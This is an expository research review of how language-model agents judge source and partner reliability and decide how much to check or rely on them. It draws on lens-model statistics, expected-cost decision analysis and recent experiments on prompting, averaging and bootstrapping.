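An investigator must know how much a label should count before calling its influence a bias. Suppose that in the grain market, records and official labels are uncorrelated and predict which sources are right with weights of 0.6 and 0.5. An agent that uses the same weights has a G of 1. If an investigator randomly reassigns the labels among the same sources, the environment's weight on labels falls to zero, and the agent's G falls to 0.77, although it judges exactly as before. If the investigator also gives every source the same record, neither cue predicts anything, so R_e is zero and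 G is undefined.

The studies of invented sources and advisers resemble the last case, so they measure how much a label sways the models but do not measure G. For that reason, Schuster and colleagues decline to say which ranking of sources is correct.

Their results could even mean that a model gives a label too little weight. Before its training, Gemma-3-4B favored agencies over social media users by only 3.4 points. For a model that starts at 50%, that preference is correct if agencies are right in 53.4% of the cases where the two conflict. If agencies are right in 80% of those cases, the preference should be 30 points.

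A model can look biased because it keeps using a cue that was valid in training but no longer helps, as Song and colleagues showed in an experiment. They invented pairs of retailers and trained three small models to choose the better of two products. If one retailer's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that retailer 70% to 75% of the time when the two products were equally good. If the name appeared on the better product in half the training pairs, they chose it about half the time.

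*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) adopts a stricter rule: if an agent can't verify a claim of expertise or consensus, and the person making it has no established record, the agent should give the claim no weight. This is a sensible defense against manipulation, but it discards evidence when some of the claims are true. Suppose half the people who claim to be grain inspectors are inspectors, and that inspectors are right 90% of the time and everyone else 60%. A claimant is then right 75% of the time. If only one claimant in twenty is an inspector, the figure falls to 61.5%, so close to the 60% for non-inspectors that the claim is almost worthless as evidence.

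Some errors are visible without such figures. The models that changed sides when the same agreement appeared in two tables instead of one were responding to layout, and GPT-4.1 gave ten million users no more weight than ten thousand. But judging whether source type or expertise has the right amount of influence requires real disagreements with known outcomes, such as two hundred cases in which an agency and a newspaper published different numbers.

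How much a label should count can also change once developers learn what agents respond to. Any developer can easily add "actively maintained" to a description, so the phrase will soon appear on abandoned tools as well, and agents will no longer be right to value it. Faghih and colleagues therefore suggest giving agents information about how each tool has performed in past use, which a developer can't change by rewriting the description.

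## Judging partners by their record and deciding how far to rely on them

Strong language models can usually tell from a short history which partner is most reliable, but many then use that knowledge badly. Some reject the answer of the partner they have just named as best, and others pay for checks and safeguards that the evidence doesn't justify.

### Learning who has been right

Agents that work together repeatedly can learn from one another's past answers, even if nobody has marked those answers right or wrong. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tested how well language models do this. A model reads five earlier questions with four peers' answers to each, then answers a new question after seeing the same peers' answers to it. Unlike the binder scenarios, which stated how many past reports had been correct, this test provides no answer key. The model has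 to solve the old questions itself, so it can judge the peers' records only as well as it knows the subject.

In the adversarial test, one peer was always right and the other three were always wrong. A single language model wrote all the peers' arguments, so writing style gave little indication of which peer was right. The table covers the condition in which peers answered the new question without explanations. MMLU-Pro contains difficult questions from many subjects, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. "No history" means that the model saw only the peers' current answers.

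| Model | MMLU-Pro: names reliable peer | MMLU-Pro: final answer right | MMLU-Pro: right with no history | GPQA: names reliable peer | GPQA: final answer right | GPQA: right with no history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 97.8% | 84.4% | 92.5% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.9% | 87.8% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 87.8% | 83.3% | 85.0% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
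| Qwen 3-4B | 96.7% | 82.2% | 70.0% | 52.5% | 62.5% or 67.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 86.7% | 83.3% | 71.1% | 40.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

Guessing would find the reliable peer 25% of the time. Four of the five models found it more than 90% of the time on MMLU-Pro, but the two small Qwen models found it only 40% to 52.5% of the time on GPQA. They could probably have done better with the information they had. Qwen 3-4B scored about 55% on GPQA by itself after training. A model that answered 55% of the old questions correctly and picked the peer that agreed with it most often would find the reliable peer about three times in four, if its errors and the weak peers' errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. The GPQA test had only 40 questions, though, so each rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points.

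Knowing the history improved final answers in nine of the ten comparisons, though sometimes by only two or three questions. But models often failed to use what they had recognized. The reliable peer was never wrong, so GPT-5-mini would have scored 98.9% on MMLU-Pro by copying whichever peer it named as reliable. It scored 87.8%. GPT-5-mini couldn't have known that the peer was perfect, but by the rule (k + 1) / (n + 2), the estimated accuracy of a peer with a record of five out of five is 6/7, or 86%. GPT-5-mini scored 80% on these questions by itself, so it still had reason to defer to the peer unless it was unusually sure of its own answer.

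Before settling on their training method, Zhou and colleagues tried rewarding models with 3 billion parameters only for correct final answers. This failed because the models learned to judge the peers' current answers and ignore the peers' records. A model that relied on the records would have done much worse when the researchers reversed the peers' reliability, so that the peer with the good record was now wrong. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on coding questions instead rose from 86.5% to 89.2%.

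The new method therefore splits the task in two. The model first summarizes only the history and must end by naming the most trustworthy peer. It then receives that summary, the new question and the peers' current answers, but not the history. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded outputs, gives one point for naming the right peer in the first stage and a separate reward for a correct answer in the second. Adding the naming reward without splitting the task lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on mathematics questions from 73.0% to 62.2%, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers. The researchers trained only the small models, and the larger ones followed the two stages without training.

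A model that relies on its partners' records will do worse when a partner with a good record makes a mistake. With the two-stage method, Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.5% on GPQA when the peer with the perfect record was right and 35.0% when that peer was wrong. It scored 90.0% alone. Using the peers therefore raises its score only if the trusted peer is wrong less than about 12% of the time. The estimated error rate for a peer with five right answers out of five is 14%, so Gemini relied on the record slightly more than five answers could justify. When all four peers were wrong, also giving Gemini its own independent answer raised its score from 35.0% to 55.0%.

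Even a reliable partner is no help if it knows only what the agent already knows. In another version of the test, Gemini 3 Flash was both the agent and the strong peer, and it scored 90.0% on GPQA working alone but 85.0% with the two-stage method. A partner's record also has to cover the right kind of work. *Σ-Mem* (2026) keeps a separate record for each peer and type of task, since a peer good at mathematics may be poor at finding facts.

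### Checking less, and checking again

An agent also shows how much it trusts a partner by how much it spends to check the partner's work. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures this in a survival game. Four agents each hold one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes when one agent volunteers the correct four-part password. Agents can see who has endorsed an answer to someone else's puzzle, but not the answer itself. Each agent starts with four coins and can spend one to see another puzzle and solve it independently. A volunteer who gives a wrong password dies. Holding back is also dangerous, because the game eliminates an agent at random if nobody volunteers in a round.

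Three of the agents are copies of the model under test. The fourth, called D, follows a script that determines which games it gets wrong. Chen compares each model with a version of itself that has no memory of earlier games, which separates trust from general caution. The table gives the average number of checks per game. The last three columns show that average multiplied by the share of checks aimed at D's puzzle.

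| Model | All checks: no memory | All checks: D always right | All checks: D wrong in game 1 | Checks of D: no memory | Checks of D: D always right | Checks of D: D wrong in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
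| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

When D was always right, the first four models cut their checking by about 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checking less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. Chen interprets the drop as trust in a proven partner, but for some models very little of the drop was in checks of D. GPT-5.1 made 2.4 fewer checks per game, of which only about 0.1 would have been checks of D and the rest checks of its own copies. This part of the experiment therefore mostly measures trust in the team.

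The response to a failure depended more clearly on the partner. After D was wrong in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed many more of their checks at D. Opus checked the whole team, including agents that had done nothing wrong, more than when D was always right. Sonnet checked just as little as when D had never failed, which is an exception to Chen's conclusion that an early failure holds back trust.

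Chen tested whether failures break established trust by having D fail twice after three correct games. Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game instead of 1.3, and Sonnet 2.9 instead of 2.2. These averages understate the reaction because they include the three games before the failures.

The models regained trust more slowly than they had formed it, and more slowly still when failures were close together. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Opus aimed 53% of its later checks at D and Sonnet 57%, compared with 37% and 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. The averages for the spread-out failures include three games played before the second failure. Adjusting for this raises Opus's share to about 43% and leaves Sonnet's almost unchanged, so both models still checked D more when the failures were close together.

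That difference is hard to justify. An agent that counted D's errors would treat the two schedules alike, and one that gave recent games more weight would trust D less after the failure in game 5. Chen suggests that the agents remember their partners as a story, in which two failures in a row establish that D is unreliable. The experiment didn't test that explanation and had only ten runs per schedule.

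Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked the most, earned the fewest coins in all six conditions. When D sometimes failed, 99% of deaths among Gemini's agents came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. GPT-5.1 earned the most in every condition, although 32% of its agents' deaths came from wrong passwords. These rankings depend on the size of the game's penalty for hesitation. Chen doesn't calculate how many checks would have been best, so the experiment shows that models check a good partner less, but not whether they check the right amount.

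### Reliance as a decision with a price

To say how much checking is right, an investigator needs to know what every action costs and what it may reveal. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, built 324 scenarios in which the prompt states all of this. Each scenario has three decisions, such as whether to delegate a job, check it, help the partner or take over. The best action at each stage has the lowest expected cost over the rest of the scenario:

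Q_t(h, a) = E[c_t | h, a] + Σ_o P(o | h, a) × V_{t+1}(h, a, o)

V_t(h) = the smallest Q_t(h, a) among the available actions, with V_4 = 0

Here h is everything the agent has seen so far, a is an action, c_t is the cost at stage t, and o is the feedback the action may bring. Q is the expected cost of taking an action now and choosing well afterwards, and V is the expected cost of choosing well from this point on. There are no costs after the third decision, so V_4 is zero, and the calculation runs backwards from the last decision to the first.

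In one scenario, a partner can do three jobs: a small job of type X, a job of type Y and a large job of type X. For each job, the agent can delegate, which is free and shows whether the partner succeeded, or buy a backup, which guarantees success but shows nothing about the partner. For the three jobs in order, a failure costs 4, 8 and 12, and a backup costs 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at each type of job. It succeeds 90% of the time if it is good and 30% of the time if it isn't, so its overall chance of success is 72%. After the first job, there is a 40% chance that a software change resets the partner's ability at X, making it equally likely to be good or bad.

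The calculation starts with the last job. If the partner succeeded at the first job, it has a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the last. Delegating then has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, which is less than the cost of the backup. If the partner failed, its chance is 51%, so delegating has an expected cost of 5.88 and the backup is better. If the agent bought a backup for the first job and learned nothing about the partner, the chance is 67.2%, so delegating has an expected cost of 3.94 and the backup is again better. The Y job doesn't affect these figures, because skill at Y is independent of skill at X. Delegating the Y job has an expected cost of 8 × 0.28 = 2.24, which is less than the cost of its backup.

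Delegating the first job has an expected immediate cost of 4 × 0.28 = 1.12. Its result lowers the expected cost of the last job from 3.5 to 0.72 × 3.18 + 0.28 × 3.5 = 3.27. Buying the backup costs 1.8 now and leaves the last job at 3.5. Adding 2.24 for the Y job gives totals of 6.63 for delegating and 7.54 for the backup. Delegating therefore saves 0.91, of which 0.68 is immediate and 0.23 comes from what the agent learns about its partner.

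### Where the models went wrong

Chu and Huang gave the scenarios to seven models, which had no access to tools. The table shows how often each model made all three decisions optimally. It also shows three kinds of first decision, which the following paragraphs explain.

| Model | All three decisions optimal | Unneeded tests bought, of 32 | Useful tests skipped, of 42 | Paid more now to learn, of 15 |
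|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 | 3 |

Getting all three decisions right is hard, since a model that is right 91% of the time on each independent decision will do so in only 75% of scenarios. An answer that the scoring program couldn't read also counted as an error and ended the scenario, so the ranking reflects both poor decisions and unreadable answers. The number of stages that DeepSeek never reached implies that at least 41 of its 77 errors were unreadable answers. When DeepSeek did choose an action, its choices cost less on average than those of any other model except GPT-5.6 Sol.

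Some models responded to evidence in the right direction but bought too much protection. Chu and Huang wrote 36 pairs of histories that differed in what the agent had learned about its partner, and checked whether the model changed its action when it should. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek changed or kept their action correctly in all 36 pairs, but Sonnet chose the best action for both histories in only 31. In one pair, the best choice was to keep the default contract after a partner's success and to use a performance contract, which costs more but can induce extra effort, after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a success and a guaranteed result after a failure. Both models would have seemed well calibrated if the test had checked only whether they reacted to the failure.

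Unnecessary tests were a more common fault. In 74 scenarios, the agent could pay to test one of two partners before work began, knowing that it might later replace one of them. Testing was not worth the fee in 32 of these scenarios, but the seven models together bought 108 tests in them. They nearly always tested the partner that would stay, which is the more sensible choice because the result remains relevant.

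One of these scenarios concerns an archive team that can test a junior source of counterexamples for a fee of 0.30. With good decisions afterwards, the expected total cost is 10.0086 without the test and 10.2624 with it. Taking out the fee gives the value of the information:

value of the test = 10.0086 − (10.2624 − 0.30) = 0.0462

The test costs 0.30 and saves the agent an expected 0.046 or so, so buying it raises the agent's expected cost by about 0.254. Six of the seven models bought it. The test would break even only if all the other costs in the scenario were about 6.5 times as large.

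Of the 108 unneeded tests, 61 would have had no value even if they had been free. A test has no value when no result would change what the agent does next, even if it provides information about a partner. For example, when a wrong wheat figure would cost the flour mill 10,000 euros and an inspector costs 2,000, the threshold for relying on a source is 80%, as before. By the (k + 1) / (n + 2) rule, the newsletter's record of 45 out of 50 gives an estimate of 88.5%. Checking one more old figure would move the estimate to 88.7% if the figure was right or 86.8% if it was wrong. Both are above 80%, so the agent would rely on the newsletter either way and shouldn't pay for the check.

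The check is worth something when the estimate is close to the threshold. A source with a record of 41 out of 50 has an estimate of 80.8%. If the check found another error, the estimate would fall to 79.2%, and hiring the inspector would save about 75 euros. The chance of that is 19%, so the check is worth about 15 euros. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) applies the same principle to questions that agents ask people, valuing each question by how much the missing fact could change the best decision.

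Models also missed chances to learn about their partners from ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first action had a slightly higher immediate cost but helped the agent learn which partner it could rely on later. For example, an agent could reserve the routes that two advisers recommended, at an expected immediate cost of 1.837, or use one adviser's route for 1.860. Reserving both reveals only whether at least one route worked. Using one route shows whether that adviser was right, which reduces the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the action with the lower immediate cost in all 15 scenarios, and Sonnet did so in 14.

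In seven of these cases, Chu and Huang also wrote a version in which the agent could buy an explicit audit. Sonnet bought it every time, so it had no general aversion to paying for information. It seems to have recognized the value of information only when the prompt presented it as a check. The wheat agent might learn as much from placing a small order based on the silo operator's figure as from a formal test, but an agent like Sonnet might overlook that.

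Sonnet also misjudged which partner to help in a scenario where two partners contributed to the same assembly job and it could pay to improve one of them. Support would raise partner P's success rate from 69% to 84.75%, and partner Q's from 55% to 77.5%. Sonnet supported Q, whose gain was larger. This would have been right if each job only needed both partners to succeed, because the chance of joint success would be 53% with support for Q and 47% with support for P. But the scenario's other options and costs made P the better choice, with an expected total of 12.4 instead of 14.3.

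### When the model has the exact probabilities

A model may choose poorly because it misjudges its partner or because it makes a bad decision from a good estimate. To separate these, Chu and Huang reran 24 of the scenarios and gave the models the correct probabilities at every stage. In the three-job scenario, for instance, the prompt after a successful first job implied a 72.5% chance that the partner was now good at X and a 70% chance that it was good at Y. The prompt didn't recommend an action or state the expected cost of any action.

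Giving the model the probabilities made surprisingly little difference. The table compares its decisions with and without them for the same history, and includes only cases where it gave a readable answer both times.

| Model | Decisions compared | Errors repaired | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 59 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 | 2 | 0 |
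| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 58 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 39 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70 | 0 | 1 |

Altogether, the models corrected 18 errors and made 10 new ones in 396 decisions. Most of the original decisions were already right, which left little room for improvement. Qwen's apparent gain was much larger, from 12 to 20 scenarios with all three decisions correct, but six of its eight improvements on matched histories involved a previously unreadable answer.

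Chu and Huang conclude that the probabilities caused new kinds of failure. Their design can't establish this, because they ran each model only once under each condition, so some of the repairs and new errors may be random variation between runs. The remaining errors do show that models can choose badly even when given the correct probabilities.

### Why a good estimate doesn't ensure good reliance

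In negotiations, too, agents can identify untrustworthy partners without benefiting from it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated 20 projects in a row. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. After each project, the agents scored one another's trustworthiness, and only these scores carried over to the next. One scoring method applied the (k + 1) / (n + 2) rule to counts of good and bad behavior, and gave older evidence less weight after each project.

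In a setting with one hard bargainer and three more flexible honest agents, Grok 4.1 Fast gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 91% of assessments. But the scores alone didn't significantly increase the number of deals. When agents received the same scores with instructions on how to use them, the agreement rate rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on the scoring method. The rate was also 12.5 to 17 points higher than when agents received the same instructions but a neutral score for everyone, so they needed both informative scores and instructions.

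Part of the problem was how the agents used the scores to decide their votes. Some expected the saboteur to reject a deal and concluded that it would fail anyway, although the four honest votes were enough to pass it. Others trusted the proposer but held out for better terms. The instructions didn't help every model. They changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement rate by no more than 4 points, and in a setting with two hard bargainers, Grok's gains of 3.5 to 8 points could have been due to chance.

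Consulting a better partner may also have little effect if the agent doesn't adopt what the partner says. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave six agents one passage each, and only two of the passages contained evidence for the answer. Agents with a memory of who had been useful consulted the evidence holders more often. The share of choices that went to evidence holders rose by 4.9 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 4.1 for Gemma-4-31B, but neither model's final answers improved detectably. When a Qwen agent and its peer disagreed, the agent's revised answer matched the peer's only about a quarter of the time. At that rate, a 5-point shift in whom the agents consult could raise their scores by only about a point, which is within the study's margin of error.

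The lens model equation can't detect these failures, because it compares judgments with a criterion and has no term for actions or costs. The bias terms of the skill score reveal when an agent overrates every source, but they too give errors of the same size the same weight, whatever they cost. Suppose again that the mill should rely only on sources that are right more than 80% of the time. The expected cost of relying on a source that is right 79% of the time is 100 euros higher than that of hiring the inspector. For a source that is right 50% of the time, it is 3,000 euros higher. Chu and Huang therefore score each decision by its *regret*, the expected cost of the chosen action minus that of the best one.

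The length of a source's record matters to the decision as well as its estimated reliability. Records of 8 correct figures out of 8 and 44 out of 48 both give an estimate of 90%. If the inspector costs 1,500 euros and a wrong figure costs 10,000, the agent should rely on sources above 85%. One more error would lower the first estimate to 82%, below that threshold, but the second only to 88%. Checking another old figure is therefore worth about 32 euros for the source with the short record and nothing for the other. An agent that rated both sources 90 would have judged their reliability correctly, but it could not tell from the ratings which source to check.

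To find the cause of a reliance error, an investigator can calculate the best action twice, first from the source's true reliability and then from the agent's rating of it. Suppose a source is right 70% of the time, the agent rates it at 90%, and relying on it is better than hiring an inspector only if its reliability is above 80%. If the agent relies on the source, its action fits its rating, so the error is in the rating. If the agent hires an inspector, it acts correctly, but only because its excessive caution offsets the inflated rating. Correcting only the rating would leave that caution in place, and the agent would still pay to inspect sources that are right 90% of the time.

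## How to correct wrong weights and inconsistent use

The remedy for an agent's errors depends on their cause. Averaging repeated ratings mainly helps an agent that applies its weights inconsistently. Correcting wrong weights is harder, and a prompt that improves the use of one cue can worsen the use of another.

### Averaging repeated ratings

Suppose an agent rates each source m times and the investigator averages the ratings. The part that follows from the cues is the same in every run, so its variance stays at R_s². The rest has a variance of 1 − R_s² in a single standardized rating. If it is independent from run to run, averaging divides that variance by m. The new consistency is the standard deviation of the first part divided by that of the whole average:

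R_s(m) = R_s / √(R_s² + (1 − R_s²) / m)

G and R_e stay the same, so when C is zero, achievement rises in proportion to R_s. The table applies the formula to agent A, which consistently relies on crests, and agent B, which has the right weights but applies them inconsistently.

| Runs averaged | Achievement of agent A | Achievement of agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
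| 9 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| 25 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| no limit | 0.29 | 0.78 |

Agent B needs ten runs per source to do better than an agent that looks only at past records, whose achievement is 0.60.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how many runs two models need to give a stable verdict. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict. The majority verdict from 11 runs had a 95% chance of matching the majority from all 50, though the least stable pairs needed 15 runs. But when Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested.

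Weaker models tend to gain more from averaging several runs. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), averaging eight runs instead of using one raised accuracy by 9.8 percentage points for the largest of three judges and 19.1 points for the smallest. With eight runs each, the smallest was still 7.8 points less accurate than the middle one. Combining every technique in the study cost more than averaging eight runs with stated criteria and was less accurate (82.6% against 83.6%).

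### Errors that every run shares

The formula assumes that the errors are independent, but a model given the same prompt often repeats its mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the number of independent runs that m correlated ones are worth, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective runs = m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

At a correlation of 0.3 between runs, eight runs are equivalent to only 2.6 independent runs. Nine runs would raise agent B's achievement to 0.41 instead of 0.59, and no number of runs could raise it above 0.45.

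Some shared errors come from the prompt, and varying the prompt can average them out. In the earlier breakdown of an agent's ratings, wording and order accounted for 20% of the variance and random variation for 5%. Averaging many runs of one prompt removes only the random variation and raises R_s from 0.77 to 0.79. Averaging over many wordings and orders also removes the 20% and raises R_s to 0.89.

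*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested language models as judges of paired answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had test-retest reliabilities above 0.95, yet Gemini chose the answer in one position about 62% of the time and Qwen about 69%. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time. Averaging equal numbers of judgments from both orders would largely cancel this preference, but repeating one order would not.

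Changing the prompt doesn't always make errors more independent. *Model Capability Dominates* assigned different reasoning strategies to different attempts at the same problem and concluded that this doesn't improve on ordinary voting.

Averaging ratings from different models can help in principle. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research on people which found that averaging different people's estimates helps more than averaging one person's repeated estimates. If the residuals of wheat agents A and B were independent, averaging one rating from each would give an achievement of 0.37. Averaging two ratings from A would give only 0.28.

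Real models often share errors, however. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If most models trust official crests, a majority vote won't correct that.

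### Replacing the agent with a model of itself

*Judgmental bootstrapping* replaces a judge with a linear model fitted to that judge's own past judgments. It is unrelated to the statistical method of resampling data that shares its name. For the wheat agent, the investigator would collect ratings of two hundred sources, estimate the weights, and from then on calculate each rating as a weighted sum of the cues. The calculated ratings have no residual, so R_s is 1 and the C term is zero. The lens model equation becomes:

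achievement of the bootstrapped model = G × R_e

With accurately estimated weights, this is 0.78 for agent B and 0.29 for agent A, the same values that averaging an unlimited number of independent runs would give. Repeating the calculation takes almost no effort, but someone has to extract the cue values for each new source.

People's judgments improve in the same way. In the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, G × R_e averaged 0.64, while the judges' achievement averaged 0.55. Models that imitated the judges would therefore have been more accurate than the judges. Karelaia and Hogarth caution that a proper test requires new cases, because these figures come from the judgments used to fit the models.

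The advantage isn't universal. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) calculated G × R_e − r_a for studies without feedback or practice. The difference was negative in 10 of the 39 tasks from medicine, business, education and psychology. The largest losses, between 0.14 and 0.19, were in Grebstein's study of Rorschach judgments. A loss means that C was positive, so the judgments contained something related to the criterion that the weighted sum left out. Grebstein's study had only 30 patients, so some of that relation may have been chance.

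An investigator can make the same mistake with an agent. Suppose, as before, that agent B also considers whether a source publishes its counting method, and that the investigator's table omits this cue. A bootstrapped model loses the cue's information and has an achievement of 0.78. Averaging B's own ratings keeps that information, so an average of 25 or more independent runs would do better than the model and could reach 0.82. Expert judges may have a similar advantage over their models. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, bootstrapping gained only 0.01 for experts, who had a high average C, compared with 0.11 for novices. Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that the gain depends on expertise, so this difference may not apply to every kind of task.

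A bootstrapped model also can't respond when the environment changes. Suppose many sources replace their equipment, so that past records become nearly useless. The environment's weight on record falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and its weight on directness rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Agent B's model would keep its old weights and achieve 0.53, while the best weighted sum would achieve 0.71. An agent that read about the new equipment might at least have a reason to adjust.

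When many outcomes are known, the investigator can fit a regression directly to them instead of imitating the agent. The expected achievement of that regression is close to R_e, whatever the agent's weights are. Bootstrapping is most useful when few outcomes are known, because it needs only the agent's ratings. But without any outcomes the investigator can't measure G, and so can't tell whether the model copies an agent like B or one like A.

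### Making an agent use a cue it has read

When a model can report a cue but gives it little weight, changing the prompt may be enough. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three Qwen models with all 500 of their scenarios. They used five versions of each prompt:

- the original prompt
- the original plus irrelevant text, about as long as the ledger described below
- the original plus a prose restatement of the facts about sources, records, evidence and times
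- the original plus a ledger, which organizes the same facts by source
- the ledger plus a rule for weighing evidence

The rule instructs the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when events occurred. It also specifies that repeated reports from one origin are not independent and that text order alone should not determine the answer. It doesn't favor either answer or specify how much weight each cue should get.

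The table shows how much each cue changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices, in percentage points. "Past record" is the shift when the two sources' records are swapped, and "independence" is the effect in the control with two messengers.

| Prompt | Past record | Independence | Event time | Text order | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 59.4 | 52.0 | −41.8 | 1.2 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.2 | 65.6 | 59.2 | −16.0 | 4.0 |
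| Restated facts | 25.6 | 44.8 | 82.8 | −6.6 | −26.2 |
| Ledger | 25.2 | 54.2 | 82.3 | −2.1 | −12.2 |
| Ledger and rule | 64.4 | 73.4 | 70.5 | −1.7 | −17.2 |

Restating facts already in the prompt raised the effect of past records from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organizing those facts in a ledger added nothing, but the rule added another 39.2 points. In Qwen3.6-27B, restatement raised the effect from 4.6 to 13.6 points, and the rule added 47.2 points to the ledger's 17.8. Random variation can't explain these changes, because both models changed only about 0.4% of their decisions when the researchers reran the original prompts. Averaging repeated runs would therefore not have corrected the neglect of past records.

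These changes would raise Qwen3.5-27B's expected accuracy from about 50% to 69%, according to the earlier calculation, which assumes the two states are initially equally likely. Under other assumptions, the larger effect could be too strong.

The other columns show side effects. Restatement reduced the effect of independence on Qwen3.5-27B's choices. It also made the model 26.2 points less likely to choose a reported state when one messenger repeated the report, although repetition is not evidence against a claim. The rule restored the effect of independence but reduced the effect of event time. Irrelevant text alone removed more than half of the text-order effect, so without that control, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the restated facts.

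The remedy didn't work on every model. Qwen3.5-9B's response to past records stayed below 1 point with every prompt, although the rule raised its response to independence from 36.2 to 58.2 points. Irrelevant text raised the effect of text order on this model from 16.7 to 34.9 points. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues added the exact counts of correct reports to the prompt. Two other 27B models then shifted by more than 20 points when the records were exchanged, but Qwen3.8-27B still didn't shift. Difficulty in counting was therefore not the main reason it ignored the records.

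Through all these changes, the three models answered every question correctly when the prompt included a trusted record of the final state. Anyone who tested only such clear cases would not have noticed that the prompts changed how the models weighted cues.

### Telling an agent the right weights

An agent with wrong weights needs to learn which cues predict the criterion. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett tried two prompts that gave a model this information. The first described each cue as a strong, moderate or weak indicator, based on a regression on the court's or the bank's past decisions. The second described how the model's weights differed from the court's or the bank's and asked the model to correct itself.

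In the court cases, the supplied policy moved the weights of eight of the ten models toward the court's. GPT-5.4-nano's cosine similarity with the court rose from −0.21 to about 0.70, Claude Haiku 4.5's from −0.06 to 0.63, and Minimax M2.7's from 0.59 to 0.77. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, which were already close to the court, gained 0.045 each, too little to distinguish from chance.

Asking a model to correct itself using feedback on its own weights was riskier. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's similarity more than the supplied policy did, but it lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's from 0.84 to 0.50. Grok had started with some of the best weights in the study.

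Neither prompt solved the credit task. The supplied policy raised the five models' similarities by between 0.01 and 0.24, but none exceeded 0.21 and accuracy stayed near 50%. Grok again reacted to feedback in an extreme way. When told that it approved fewer applicants than the bank's 70%, it raised its approval rate from 37.5% to 99.5%. If only the cutoff is wrong, it is safer to ask the model for a rating and calculate a new cutoff.

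With the supplied policy, the models gave more weight to some of the cues it described as important. The share of weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and the share on loan duration rose from 0.06 to 0.18. These shares measure the size of a weight but not its direction, so a model could give an attribute the right amount of weight and still treat the wrong values as good signs. That may be one reason overall similarity remained low. The models didn't adopt the bank's weight on sex and personal status, and four of the five reduced their weight on whether the applicant was a foreign worker. Weller and Barkett can't tell whether the models were avoiding discrimination or were generally unable to adopt the policy.

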